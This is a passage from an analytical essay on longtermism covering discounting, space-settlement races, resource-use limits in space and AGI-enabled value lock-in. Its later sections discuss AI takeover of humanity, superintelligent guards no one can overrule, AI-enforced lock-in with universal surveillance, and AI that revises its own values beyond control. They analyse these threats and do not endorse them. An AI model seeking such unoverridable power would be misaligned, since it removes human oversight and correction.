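Bostrom and Ord get such large totals partly because they count well-being in the distant future as fully as well-being today. Ord considers four reasons economists give for discounting:

- Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them. He accepts this as a reason to discount money, but not to discount well-being itself.
- People may simply prefer benefits to come sooner. However, experiments suggest that they care little about timing when the benefits go to others.
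- Humanity may not survive to enjoy later benefits. Ord would include this risk directly in estimates of the future, which also allows for choices that change it.
- An endless future could contain infinite value, which would make plans impossible to compare. He avoids this by considering only futures of finite length.

Owe and Baum defend giving all times equal weight with a thought experiment. If people had to choose a policy without knowing when they would live, the only fair choice would be to give every period equal weight. This is a good argument against neglecting people because of when they are born. But it does not show that a longer history or a larger population would be better, because everyone making the choice knows they will live at some time.

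Discounting would overturn Bostrom's preference for safety over speed. At a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year lowers its present value by about 1%. If survival is otherwise nearly certain, the delay is as bad as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting, but if it depends on distant galaxies, it holds only at very low discount rates. The far side of the Virgo Supercluster is tens of millions of light-years away, so reaching it would take at least tens of millions of years. For 10³⁸ minds that far in the future to count for more than today's population, the discount rate would have to be below roughly 0.0001% a year. Nearby resources could still matter at ordinary rates. At 1%, the 10²⁵ minds that Bostrom thinks a single star could support would outweigh today's population if people could create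 them around the Sun within about 3,500 years. Someone who discounts at that rate should therefore care mainly about nearby resources and want to use them quickly.

### Who benefits from a longer history

People who reject discounting may still doubt that creating more happy people makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, people have duties mainly to those who exist now or will exist whichever policies people choose today. Almost any major policy changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so this view leaves out most people in the distant future.

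Bostrom argues that someone with this view should consider preventing sudden extinction very important, but comparable to reducing poverty or disease. He supposed that extinction would shorten the lives of the roughly six billion people then alive by an average of 40 years. The stakes would be much higher if some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%.

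Speed then matters much more, because about 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or roughly 0.75%, die each year. If advanced technology would save everyone still alive when it arrived, a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would justify a delay of only about 16 months, compared with over ten million years on the total view.

On the person-affecting view, people have no reason to care about lives that would not otherwise exist. An awkward consequence is that they have no reason to avoid a policy that fills the distant future with miserable people, as long as different people would have lived under the alternative. Someone could avoid this consequence by counting such people's misery and not their happiness, but they would need to explain the difference.

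In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman finds it hard to say why, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, human extinction would be better later than sooner, particularly if it does not matter how many people there are. He thinks people have better reasons to care from the standpoint of their own generation.

Lenman's doubt is strongest against the idea that lasting longer is good in itself. It is weaker against the view that more good lives make the world better, since later extinction would allow more of them. Civilization could also last a very long time without any generation aiming at a trillion years, if each one wanted its children to live well and its work to continue. But these concerns might not be enough to make people prepare for dangers thousands of years away.

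### What people would spread

Owe and Baum think it is a moral mistake to value only humans for their own sake, because other animals also seek to live and can feel pleasure and pain. They disagree about which nonhumans matter, but this makes little difference to long-term survival. If nobody settles space, every species on Earth will die out, so people who value nature for its own sake also have reason to protect a civilization that could carry some of it elsewhere.

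How to achieve the most depends heavily on what a person values. Someone who values only humans would want to expand the human population, while others might prefer to spread wild ecosystems or digital minds. They could disagree about how to use the same planet, because turning it into computers might create many happy minds but would destroy anything living there. For someone who values a species for its own sake, saving it from extinction could be what Ord calls a gain, because it would add value in every year that the species survived. But if expansion mostly spread suffering, each extra year would make the total worse.

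### Whether present efforts last

Even someone who accepts the total view may be unable to do much for the distant future. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of extinction over the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes, very cautiously, that all human labour during that time could reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it would reduce the risk by about 2 in 100 trillion.

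The benefit of saving a civilization would last only until a later event made the effort irrelevant. Another disaster might destroy the civilization, or a new one might have arisen by then even if the first had died. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that the effort still matters after *t* years is exp(−*rt*). This resembles discounting, but it reflects doubt about whether the effort's effects will last, not a preference for earlier benefits.

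If people stay on Earth and civilization produces six billion years of healthy life annually, the $1 million adds an average of 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year its effect lasts. The effect would have to last more than 80 million years to match the public health programmes. If people spread between the stars, the potential benefit grows with the volume they settle. Tarsney assumes they travel at a tenth of light speed and that each star supports 300 million people. On these assumptions, reducing extinction risk is the better use of the money if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years.

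He chose most of these figures to make the case for the distant future difficult. If $1 million could reduce extinction risk by one in ten billion, and people in the solar system produced a hundred times as much value each year, spending the money on reducing that risk would do more good than spending it on public health, even if a nullifying event happened every 170 years.

Allowing for uncertainty also favours reducing extinction risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events will happen no more than once in a million years. Even with Tarsney's cautious estimate of what $1 million can do, reducing extinction risk would be worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programmes. But this advantage depends on a one-in-a-million combination of assumptions, as well as a tiny chance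 that the money makes any difference. Tarsney worries that such reasoning lets remote possibilities of enormous benefits determine the choice. He also notes that people with more optimistic estimates would have less reason to worry.

He tentatively concludes that people should plan for thousands or millions of years, but probably not billions or trillions. If a nullifying event happens every 100,000 years on average, 99% of the expected benefit from settling the stars would come within about a million years of 3022, when his model begins.

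A trillion-year civilization would need to be far more stable than this. Anyone who expects such stability has reason to think that preventing extinction now could matter for a very long time, unless another civilization would soon replace humanity. Tarsney expects reforms to institutions or social values to have less durable effects, because later generations could undo a reform, or make it themselves if people today did not.

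## Competition for resources in space

A civilization that saves energy for the distant future benefits only if nobody else takes it first. Fishers who leave fish in the open sea to catch later have the same problem. Several groups might each want to use the stars' energy slowly and still use up a large part of it racing to reach the stars first.

Suppose two groups want a star system worth 100 units of energy, and each group's chance of getting it equals its share of the energy that the two spend on trying. If one group spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first expects a net gain of

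100*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*

If the two groups agreed to divide the system and spent nothing, each would gain 50 units. Without an agreement, a group that spent nothing would lose everything to a rival that spent a single unit. The only stable outcome is for each to spend 25, because neither can then do better by changing its own spending. Together they use up half the prize. Ten equal groups would use up 90 units. All the groups would be better off under an agreement, but only if they could trust one another to keep it.

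### The fastest way to move a frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what happens when such a race continues for many generations. In his model, settlers land at a star and build a colony, which uses the star's resources to grow and then to launch "seeds" towards other stars. Many seeds fail on the way. The first to reach an unsettled star owns it and starts the cycle again. Hanson makes these main assumptions:

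- Settlers have varied or changeable values, so some of them will try faster strategies than others.
- Colonies are autonomous and can act on their own values.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to a star before landing there.
- The process lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.
- Technology has stopped improving, and nothing travels faster than light.

Let *x* be the distance from one colony to the next, *T* the time between one landing and the next, and *G* the average number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey. The settlers who end up at the frontier are those whose strategy gives the

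maximum *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1

The colonizing groups in front spread as fast as they can while still leaving each colony at least one surviving successor. This happens even if nobody intends it, because slower groups fall behind and, after enough generations, only the fastest remain in front.

At the frontier, *G*, the average number of seeds from each colony that succeed, is exactly 1. If it were 2, settlers could launch fewer seeds a little earlier, or send them further, and still expect a successor. Any group that did so would pull ahead, so the fastest settlers are those who have given up every extra successor for speed.

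In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying fail every 10 light-years. The table compares three launch dates. In each case, settlers send their seeds as far as they can while still expecting one to arrive.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light-years) | Years per generation | Frontier speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
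| 100 | 16 | 40 | 180 | 22% |
| 150 | 1,024 | 100 | 350 | 29% |
| 400 | 4,096 | 120 | 640 | 19% |

Launching after 150 years advances the frontier fastest, although only one of the 1,024 seeds survives. If settlers sent the same seeds only 40 light-years, 64 would survive, but the frontier would advance at just 17% of light speed. Waiting 400 years is too long because the colony is growing too slowly by then. Hanson finds that if the risk per light-year is constant, frontier settlers launch only once growth at home has begun to slow, and that they would give up a great deal for sturdier seeds, since a million seeds that can travel twice as far are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

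### What the race leaves behind

Hanson argues that frontier settlers would leave large amounts of a star's light and gas unused. They want resources that let a colony grow quickly, and collecting most of the light or extracting the gas might take too long. He compares the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. He also suggests that such a wave of settlement could have passed this way long ago, which would help to explain the Fermi paradox.

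He also doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the race would destroy, and it could be tiny. A colony that collected all the light of a Sun-like star for a thousand years would use about a ten-millionth of what the star gives off in its lifetime. The loss would be much larger if settlers could release a star's energy quickly, for instance by feeding its gas to a black hole.

Slower settlers could also use what the first wave left. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would have covered about half the volume. He says that neglecting such waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

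In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson applied the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of those descendants, so he presented the scenario as a possibility without claiming it was likely. He also argued that a colony would lose very little speed if a few people stayed behind when its seeds left, and that those people could develop their star and resettle its neighbours. Defending a developed star would take far fewer resources than invading it, so the first to settle down could keep it indefinitely.

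Regions far behind the frontier would then be "lively and full", and their character would depend on which settlers had chosen to stay. Selection works against staying, but only weakly. Since most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, Hanson's model is more informative about how people would live at the edge than about what would happen to most of the stars. Even so, the early settlers would have used up the quickest resources to exploit.

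### How long selection has to work

The model also needs many generations of settlers, each competing with the last. In 2008 Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so settlers would have to stop often. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, starts from earlier work suggesting that a civilization could instead use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, and that the probes could then settle the stars inside each. Expansion would then take only a few generations, leaving little time for faster strategies to win out. Nobody has built such a probe, so the length of a feasible voyage remains one of the main uncertainties.

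The expansion of the universe also limits the race. If one civilization cares only about spreading and its neighbour wants to fill its stars with good lives, the neighbour can race just as hard until the last reachable galaxies have owners, and only then start using its resources for what it values. The instructions to do this would add very little to a probe's weight. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, or about four days late, which would matter far less than chance delays.

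Only a finite number of galaxies are reachable, so that small handicap never has time to become important. In an endless universe, it would eventually let the faster civilization surround the slower one. The patient civilization would also have no reason to burn the last stars it reached, because it would have nowhere further to expand.

This is a strong reply to the fear that settlers who care only about speed will end up with everything, but it assumes that the patient civilization can copy its values accurately and keep its self-control for billions of years. The race could also consume a lot of resources, since the patient side must use as much as its rival until the last stars are taken. If two such civilizations divided the reachable universe evenly, about half of it could still support good lives, minus whatever they used up during the race.

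### What extra speed buys

The energy needed to accelerate a ship rises without limit as its speed approaches that of light. This might restrain a race, because going faster soon takes too much energy, or make it more wasteful, because each side has to use far more energy to stay ahead. The table shows the energy needed for a journey of 1,000 light-years, counting only the ship's kinetic energy, in multiples of the energy contained in the ship's mass.

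| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of motion | Travel time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111.1 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010.1 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001.0 |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 1,000.1 |

Each nine added to a ship's speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, takes more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves less than a tenth as much time. If ships left at different times or had to dodge obstacles, saving the last few months of travel would rarely decide which arrived first. If everything else were equal, though, even a day's lead could be worth a great deal, because the first to arrive would take the whole star.

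Other limits make extreme speeds less attractive. A ship must carry the fuel it needs to slow down on arrival. By Sandberg's formula, a ship travelling at 87% of light speed needs a launch mass at least 3.7 times its payload if its rocket is perfect, and about 64,000 times if it uses fusion. Dust grains hit a fast ship with explosive force, and the thin gas between the stars irradiates it. Once ships reach the highest speed they can survive, using more energy no longer makes them arrive sooner.

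Sandberg therefore doubts that speed alone would waste a significant share of the universe. Even if settlers gave each ship a hundred million times more energy than it needs to reach 87% of light speed, the region supplying that energy would be only 464 times as wide, which is still very small compared with the space they could reach.

The number of ships has no such natural limit. Even when every ship travels at top speed, a group can improve its chances by sending more, and Sandberg compares the extra ships to lottery tickets. This is again the contest in which two groups waste half the prize. The risk of large waste therefore comes more from sending too many ships than from sending them too fast. How much settlers could waste this way depends on how quickly they can turn a star's resources into ships.

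Waste also depends on how evenly the rivals are matched. Sandberg shows that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, because it can send ships of the same mass to the same stars and give each ship more energy. If the weaker group concentrates on a few stars, the stronger one can do the same. The weaker group's best hopes are secrecy, or luck once both have reached the speed limit. A clearly stronger group could therefore win without using much more than its rival, while nearly equal groups might each use a large share of their resources.

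However, a group with more resources can still lose if it is careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends ships at 83% of light speed to a star 200 light-years away, arriving after 240 years. A weaker group whose ships reach only 55% of light speed would take 361 years. But if the weaker group first spends 7 to 40 years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster ships and arrive first, in as little as 214 years in total. Sandberg points out that the stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself. Competition would therefore probably begin close to home, where groups are still near enough to enforce rules on one another.

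### Stopping the race before it starts

Sandberg warns that rules for using space must be in place before settlers lose contact, because nobody can enforce cooperation across the distances that will separate them. He also fears that bad rules could lead people to use energy too early. Early use matters less if Bennett and colleagues are right that waiting for a colder universe gains little, but the problem of enforcement would remain.

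Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competing groups can first travel between the stars. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, later and richer ships can overtake anyone who leaves early to break the rules. Overtaking them gets harder as growth slows. Suppose a group heads without permission for a star 100 light-years away. If it travels at half the speed of light, pursuers travelling at 90% could leave almost 89 years later and still arrive first. If it travels at 99%, even a pursuer at almost the speed of light would have to leave within about a year.

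Rules inside the Solar System would be easier to enforce, since messages there take hours rather than centuries. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that humanity use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material for as long as its economy grows exponentially. Three doublings from one-eighth would exhaust the supply. At 3.5% annual growth, use doubles every 20 years, so people would have 60 years after reaching the limit to end the growth. A lower limit would give more warning, but small errors in the growth rate would make the date of exhaustion so uncertain that people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

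The limit would not restrict anyone for a long time. Elvis and Milligan estimate that people would reach it in about 400 years at 3.5% growth. They calculate that one-eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, although by their figures it is only about 600,000 times if people leave the four largest asteroids alone. Mining the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, would delay exhaustion by only about 60 years.

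The limit applies to the Solar System as a whole, so people could use more than an eighth of one asteroid if they left more of another alone. They could protect a particular place by counting material taken from it double toward the limit. Elvis and Milligan would measure use by mass in the asteroid belt and by surface area on planets and large moons. They would drop the limit if growth ended for good or people had a reliable way to stop it.

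They are much less specific about who would enforce the limit. They prefer continuing negotiation among everyone with a stake, because they doubt that a central authority could control the whole Solar System. To warn against relying on such an authority, they describe an ancient European forest that survived the twentieth century partly through Soviet control but is now at risk. They also accept that people would try to cheat any system of trade-offs, as some did with carbon trading.

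The best argument given for setting a limit on resource use in space early is that people can agree on one more easily before anyone makes money by exceeding it. But the agreement would have to bind companies and governments that will not exist for centuries. In Hanson's model, settlers leave when growth at home slows, so a limit might also drive those who refused to stop growing to other stars, where it would not apply.

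Some writers want much stricter protection. According to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), their proposals would keep planets and moons as free as possible from any influence from Earth, including robotic probes. They take the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that such rules can work. But a national government enforces the Wilderness Act, and countries have had little chance to profit from breaking the Antarctic Treaty. They would have more to gain from breaking a rule that protected a valuable asteroid. These writers also want to act early, while people have done little in space, but an early agreement will work only if states are willing to defend it later.

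Another approach is to start with temporary rules. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists the governance of deep space among the projects worth starting now, before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join, and permanent ones took effect nine years later.

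Temporary rules would suit mining in the Solar System, where members could watch one another and withhold trade from anyone who cheated. They would also reduce the danger, described in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that the first division of space after AGI could become permanent. However, they do not work well for ships leaving the Solar System, because if an agreement lapsed after 20 years, nobody could renegotiate with settlers already most of the way to another star.

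Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) contains the most detailed proposal for enforcement. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI as a guard. After landing, the guard would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would stop launches that broke rules against racing and let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. The idea comes from the AI Futures Project, which mentioned it in material accompanying *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments should handle advanced AI.

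Forethought wants the guards to be local because the neighbours of a conquered galaxy might need millions of years to find out and punish the conqueror, and each would prefer to leave the job to somebody else. A local guard could act before the attack, and could also enforce contracts between distant star systems, whose inhabitants otherwise could not check whether the other side was keeping its promises.

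Guards would solve enforcement at the destination, but somebody would still have to control every launch from the Solar System, because one unguarded probe with a good lead could start its own frontier. Sandberg's result suggests that a coalition with most of the resources could overtake rivals who left openly, but it might not notice a secret launch in time. The proposal therefore depends on governments reaching an agreement, or one of them becoming dominant, before the first probe leaves.

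Bad rules enforced by the guards could be almost impossible to remove, and a flaw shared by every guard would threaten every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce the danger of a shared flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has separated the galaxies. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

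Forethought also admits that nobody knows how much a race would waste. If it would waste only a millionth of the reachable resources, preventing a race would be a poor reason to put every colony under a guard that nobody could overrule. The case for such a guard would then have to rest on other dangers, such as a settlement that could trigger vacuum decay.

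## Keeping values and institutions stable with advanced AI

A guard that no colony could overrule would be only as good as the rules it enforced. Similarly, if a civilization uses AI to make itself last, how good the result is depends on the values the AI acts on. Aligned AI reliably acts on the values and intentions that people mean it to serve, so it affects both what a civilization sustains and how long it can sustain it.

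Owe and Baum see three roles for advanced AI in long-term sustainability. It could help people deal with threats such as global warming and pandemics, it could itself be a threat if it effectively took over the world, and it could help life from Earth settle in space. Their 2021 survey of 82 publications found that researchers had paid little attention to such questions. Of these publications, 74 gave no time scale, 66 dealt with the environment, and only 10 clearly valued anything other than humans for its own sake. Seven discussed how to keep AI systems going, but only as useful tools. None considered sustaining AI systems that might matter for their own sake.

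### Lasting badly and failing to last

A civilization can last after it has lost everything that made it worth sustaining. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. That civilization might manage its energy perfectly and survive until the last stars burned out, but it would be worthless if nothing in it could feel or care about anything.

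People could produce a similar result without losing control to AI. A dictator might design new citizens, digital or biological, to approve of the regime. Such a country would need no secret police because nobody would want to rebel, and it could stay peaceful for a million years even if its founder's values were terrible.

MacAskill also questions how much human survival affects whether this part of the universe has a civilization. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. If both chances were 50%, human extinction would have a 25% chance of leaving the region empty. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives there, and its value would depend on whether humans would do better than their replacements.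 These probabilities are guesses, and Tonn and Bostrom are much less willing to count on intelligence evolving again.

A civilization with good intentions can also fail to last. An AI that faithfully served people who discounted the future at 1% a year might help them use up nearly all of a finite stock within a millennium. Their concern for later generations could fade through value drift, gradual change that nobody chose. If each generation had a 1% chance of permanently abandoning that concern, the concern would have about a 50% chance of lasting 69 generations, or about 1,700 years.

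### An institution that could last a trillion years

The most detailed argument that AI could prevent such drift is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022. They assume that AGI exists and can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They define lock-in as an important feature of the future going from very uncertain to largely settled, and claim that AGI would make this technically feasible for a wide variety of values. They do not claim that people will choose to lock in values, or that they should.

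They begin with the reasons why past governments fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. New technologies spread new ideas, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Soldiers and officials sometimes join a coup or stand aside while others carry it out. Finnveden and colleagues then argue that AGI could remove all these causes:

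1. People could store their values in a mind instead of a document. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about technologies they never imagined, but people could question a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed many hard cases with an institution's founders.
2. Digital error correction could keep that mind unchanged for millions or billions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.
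3. AI systems could do all the institution's essential work, so it would not depend on people with aims of their own.
4. The institution could test these systems, make them supervise one another and reset them to an earlier state if their values began to drift.
5. If it began with unchallenged economic and military power, it could stop anyone from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.
6. It could therefore survive for at least millions of years, and perhaps until usable energy ran out.

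Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about aligning AI and preventing drift. Setting aside the possibility of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they claim there is at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

### Voting among copies

Error correction is the easiest step to check. Suppose a computer stores one bit of information, and each copy of it has an independent 1% chance of flipping in a century. At the end of each century, the computer compares the copies and resets any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, it loses the information only if at least two flip in the same century, which has a probability of

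3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in a century | Years until a wrong majority is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6,900 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 230,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 7 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 5.7 billion |
| 21 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

A whole mind needs far more than one bit. If it took 10¹⁵ bits, 37 copies would keep the chance of even one wrong bit in a trillion years at about one in 700. More frequent checks would also help. With three copies, checking every year instead of every century would make errors about a hundred times rarer.

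Practical methods need less storage than this. Finnveden and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for long messages, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as desired. Voting also works for calculations, if several machines do each part and pass on the most common answer. Correcting errors uses energy, so error-corrected storage cannot outlast a finite energy supply.

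As with backup settlements, the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a flaw in their shared software had a one-in-a-million chance each century of corrupting all of them, the mind would have only a 50% chance of lasting 69 million years, however many copies there were.

### Old instructions in a new world

An AI may stop acting as its makers intended even if its data is stored perfectly and its computer never makes an error. To run an institution, it has to learn about a changing world, and learning may alter its values. Human values seem to be closely connected to habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI values are similar, it will be hard to rule out changes in them as the AI learns.

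Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking an unaltered copy of the original mind whenever a difficult question comes up, and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could wake several copies and give each the facts in a different order, to check that the order doesn't affect their verdicts.

Suppose the founders' instruction was to make all major decisions democratically, and a million digital people later asked for the vote. If their number doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans in just over a year. Giving them the vote would give them control of everything, but refusing might exclude most of the population from democracy. Either choice could be consistent with the founders' instruction. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill admits that he has no good answer to how humans and digital minds should share power. The founders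 might have had no answer either, in which case an exact copy of their minds would not contain one.

Voting among copies helps much less here, because copies of the same mind are likely to make the same mistakes. If five judges each had an independent 10% chance of misreading an instruction, the majority would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if some feature of the new situation gave each judge a 60% chance of misreading the instruction, the majority would be wrong 68% of the time.

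A very cautious institution could avoid hard questions by banning philosophical research, or by halting technological progress so that nothing unfamiliar ever happened. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. However, they note that a civilization that froze its technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. It would then be in what Bostrom calls a sustainable state, but not on a sustainable trajectory.

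If AI systems can suffer, repeatedly resetting them and testing their loyalty under stress might also do enormous harm. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this problem but largely set it aside, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could achieve. An institution that rejected these methods as cruel might have to accept more drift.

### Who could overthrow it

Natural disasters would be a fairly small threat. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly because dust could block sunlight and kill crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Human opponents would be harder to deal with. Short of replacing the whole population, the most extreme defence Finnveden and colleagues consider is having a loyal AI watch each person all the time.

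They estimated in 2022 that computer chips renting for about $10 an hour could do roughly as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's annual output. But they report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the annual cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could prevent others from building devastating weapons or leaving for space without permission.

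The argument is weaker on how an institution would become so powerful, since it assumes this has already happened. MacAskill expects AI progress to accelerate so sharply that a small lead could give one country or alliance decisive power. If progress is more gradual, rivals will have time to catch up. He suggests lock-in could happen without a single winner, if rival countries had AI systems enforce a treaty and could inspect how those systems worked. Lock-in could also happen through space settlement, if star systems are as easy to defend as Hanson expects.

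A dominant institution would still face two dangers. A successful hack might spread through a centralized system and do worldwide damage, and Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about sabotage. More powerful aliens might also arrive. Models that Finnveden and colleagues cite put first contact billions of years away, so this danger matters much more for a trillion-year plan than for a million-year one. They think distant colonies could stay loyal without regular contact if they started with the same fixed values, but the selection among settlers that Hanson describes would still be a danger wherever values could vary.

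### Getting the values right at the start

All this assumes that people can give AI the values they intend. By October 2026 nobody had shown how to do this reliably for very advanced AI, and the most capable systems still sometimes acted outside the limits their developers had set. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would require solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough. They say a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban less reliable competitors, and that its AI systems would not need to share its values exactly.

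They suggest that one imperfect transfer of values to AI could be better than many imperfect transfers between human generations. Suppose the transfer to AI had a 10% chance of losing a particular value, and the AI's values never changed afterwards. If each human generation had a 1% chance of losing that value, the total risk would reach 10% after about eleven generations, or less than 300 years. Over a million years, the single transfer would be much safer for anyone who was sure that the value was right.

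Generational change also corrects mistakes, so preventing it would preserve people's errors along with whatever they had got right. If AI had enforced the United States Constitution exactly as its framers understood it in 1789, it would have protected slavery as well as elected government. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, people who lived forever or chose their children's beliefs could end it.

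Lock-in could happen without anyone planning for eternity. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Thirty-seven such periods would cover more than a trillion years. If the government had a 99% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 69% chance of surviving them all. The hard part is keeping the odds that high as the periods get longer, and nobody has experience of doing so beyond the first few.

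Whether such permanence is possible also affects how much people can do now for the distant future. Tarsney expected later generations to undo most reforms. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't prove change will continue, since a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but always comes to rest. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Guive Assadi, therefore treats the lock-in of values, institutions and the distribution of power as ways to shape the future, separate from preventing extinction. The roulette analogy is a good reason to take lock-in seriously, but it cannot show that civilization will settle. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

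### Keeping options open

If today's values are probably wrong in some ways, it makes sense to postpone permanent choices. In his 2022 book, MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape. In a review of the book, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein takes this as advice not to impose present judgements on later generations, who will probably understand more. The book's ideal is a "long reflection", in which people are "safe from calamity" and can work out what kind of society would be best. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says this would be worth many centuries of effort before people fixed their values or spread to the stars.

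How long to reflect depends on how safe the world is in the meantime. Suppose people who locked in their values today would have a 30% chance of getting them right, and each century of reflection removed a tenth of the remaining chance of error. Suppose also that each century brought a risk *h* of catastrophe or of someone imposing bad values permanently. After *n* centuries, the chance of a good outcome would be

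(1 − 0.7 × 0.9^*n*) × (1 − *h*)^*n*

| Risk per century | Best time to reflect | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 centuries | 63% |
| 10% | 3 centuries | 36% |
| 20% | None | 30% |

These numbers are invented, and real reflection might make values worse. But the numbers show why MacAskill wants safety first, since waiting in a very dangerous world would do more harm than good.

A 14-century delay in settling space would matter little by comparison because, on Ord's estimates, almost all of the universe we can reach now would still be reachable.

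Keeping options open would require some stability, since people would have to stop anyone from seizing power and ending the debate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It could fix basic rights while leaving most other questions open. The founders would still have to decide who could vote and what counted as honest reflection, so they would lock in at least some choices.

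MacAskill would put expiry dates on all major new laws, not only on the institutions that govern space. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal in a letter to James Madison, arguing that every law should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computing rather than a number of years. This would matter if digital minds thought a thousand times faster than humans, because they would experience a 20-year law as lasting 20,000 years. However, an expiry date does little good if those in power can ignore it.

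The choice between stability and correction also arises in designing AI. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, but it could also serve a tyrant. A value-aligned AI is designed to do good. It might give leaders better advice, and if people lost control of it anyway, it might still build a fairly good future. MacAskill thinks both approaches are useful. He would prefer to give AI a sound way of thinking about ethics instead of a fixed list of values, because an AI could use even a slightly faulty method to find and fix its errors, but would tend to protect values that were slightly wrong. He doubts that companies will build such AI, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy. An AI that could revise its own values would also be harder to control.

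In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. The idea resembles Bostrom's sustainable trajectory but requires more than avoiding catastrophe. MacAskill has not shown how people who disagree about what an ideal future is could tell whether their society was on course for one.

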